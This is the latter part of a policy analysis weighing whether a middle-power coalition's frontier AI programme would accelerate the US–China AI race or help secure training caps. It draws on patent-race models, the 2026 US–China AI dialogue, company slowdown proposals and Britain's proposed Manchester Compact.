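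The model has one race with one winner, and the teams cannot sign agreements. So it describes what would happen if the coalition's offer failed, and does not address whether the offer would succeed. It also assumes that each team minds losing to any rival equally. Both leaders might mind losing to Canada or the Netherlands less than losing to each other, which would soften the effect.

Older economic models of patent races deal with speed rather than caution. In 1979 Glenn Loury assumed that firms pay for their research in advance, and found that each spends less when another joins. In reply, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde assumed in 1980 that firms pay as they go, and found that each spends more. In both models the invention arrives sooner with the extra firm. AI companies buy chips in advance but pay for staff and electricity as they go, so these models don't settle whether the existing companies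 would speed up if another joined.

### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a government dialogue on AI. In July, Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". He expected the most important decisions to be made within each country, out of self-interest, and recommended that the two governments exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities.

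Events since then mostly support his view. The September dialogue covers testing and incident reports, not limits on what either side can build. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, while Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The two presidents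 expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Trump has softened his language a little. In September he called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the November interview he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he would work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. But he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said (Financial Express, *China has no guardrails*).

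Trump also said that China has no guardrails. Sheehan writes that China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and that they have not dramatically slowed its companies. Many of these regulations concern control of information rather than the dangers of frontier models, so Trump is not entirely wrong about guardrails against those dangers. But leaders who believe the other side has no restraints tend to refuse limits, and a third developer would do nothing to correct that belief.

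The companies have asked for more than either government has offered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In his second essay, on 30 November, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next. He also wants regulators to be able to block training. OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

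*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that none of this had become law eleven weeks after the first essay. The accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could afford to follow the rules and small ones could not.

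Even the companies' proposals would not satisfy a coalition that wanted a cap. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and has not suggested any values for them. He also thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first. Zvi thinks this objection assumes that China would not pause too, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone who mattered. A new frontier programme elsewhere would add another party that such a pause had to include.

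### Openings for an outsider

An offer to stop would have to be made in talks that are not designed for bargaining. Sheehan argues that the American–Chinese dialogue must not become a place where China promises more safety in return for chips, since a half-hearted concession to another country would not make AI safe. This is a fair point about safety research, which depends on people's effort, but it applies less to a cap on training, which inspectors could check even if the government had agreed to it reluctantly. Still, if American officials took Sheehan's advice, a coalition offering to give up its programme in return for a cap would have nobody to negotiate with.

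Britain has found an opportunity to seek an international agreement without having a frontier AI programme. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and Hassabis endorsed his call.

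Britain can offer its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British institute therefore costs less than a thousandth as much each year as Leicht's project, and it gives Washington and Beijing something they might want without adding to the race.

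The compact contains no cap or slowdown, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign it at a summit in November 2027, so AI would advance for almost another year before governments agreed even to that. His approach may get middle powers into the talks, as testing a bomb got Britain into the test ban negotiations, but Britain had little influence on the terms.

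Congress may offer a better chance of winning limits than the dialogue. If Congress takes up anything like Amodei's proposals, opponents will argue that slowing American companies would let others overtake them. Middle powers could weaken that argument by promising to hold their own developers to the same rules. A coalition that had just launched a $500 billion programme would strengthen the argument, unless it had already offered to stop if Congress passed the law under debate.

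### When each outcome is more likely

The offer is more likely to win limits if leaders in Washington and Beijing come to think that speed is dangerous to themselves as well as expensive. It also helps if the coalition gets most of its computing chips before anyone takes it seriously, and if it is close enough to the frontier that the United States and China could not quickly make its models obsolete. Inspectors would have to be able to assure each country that the other was keeping to the cap. The coalition would also need rules that made it as easy to stop building capability as to continue.

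The programme is more likely to speed up the race if it gets close enough to worry the leaders while they still think they can win. A partly funded programme would spend most of its time in that position. The risk increases if the coalition recruits from the leading companies without protecting what the recruits know, or if Beijing sees the programme as American.

With the budgets governments have approved, the leaders would probably ignore the programme. It would then cost its members money and spread some methods, but would not change the race much. If governments funded it properly in the politics of late 2026, racing looks more likely than limits, because Trump treats a competitor as a reason to hurry and neither leader has proposed a cap.

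A serious accident or a new president could change that quickly. A coalition with a half-built programme and a written offer might then be well placed to negotiate, as NATO was when Gorbachev took power. But NATO waited more than five years for him, and its missiles kept their value. A coalition that waited as long would pay about $125 billion a year to stay near the frontier, and it would be adding to the race all that time.
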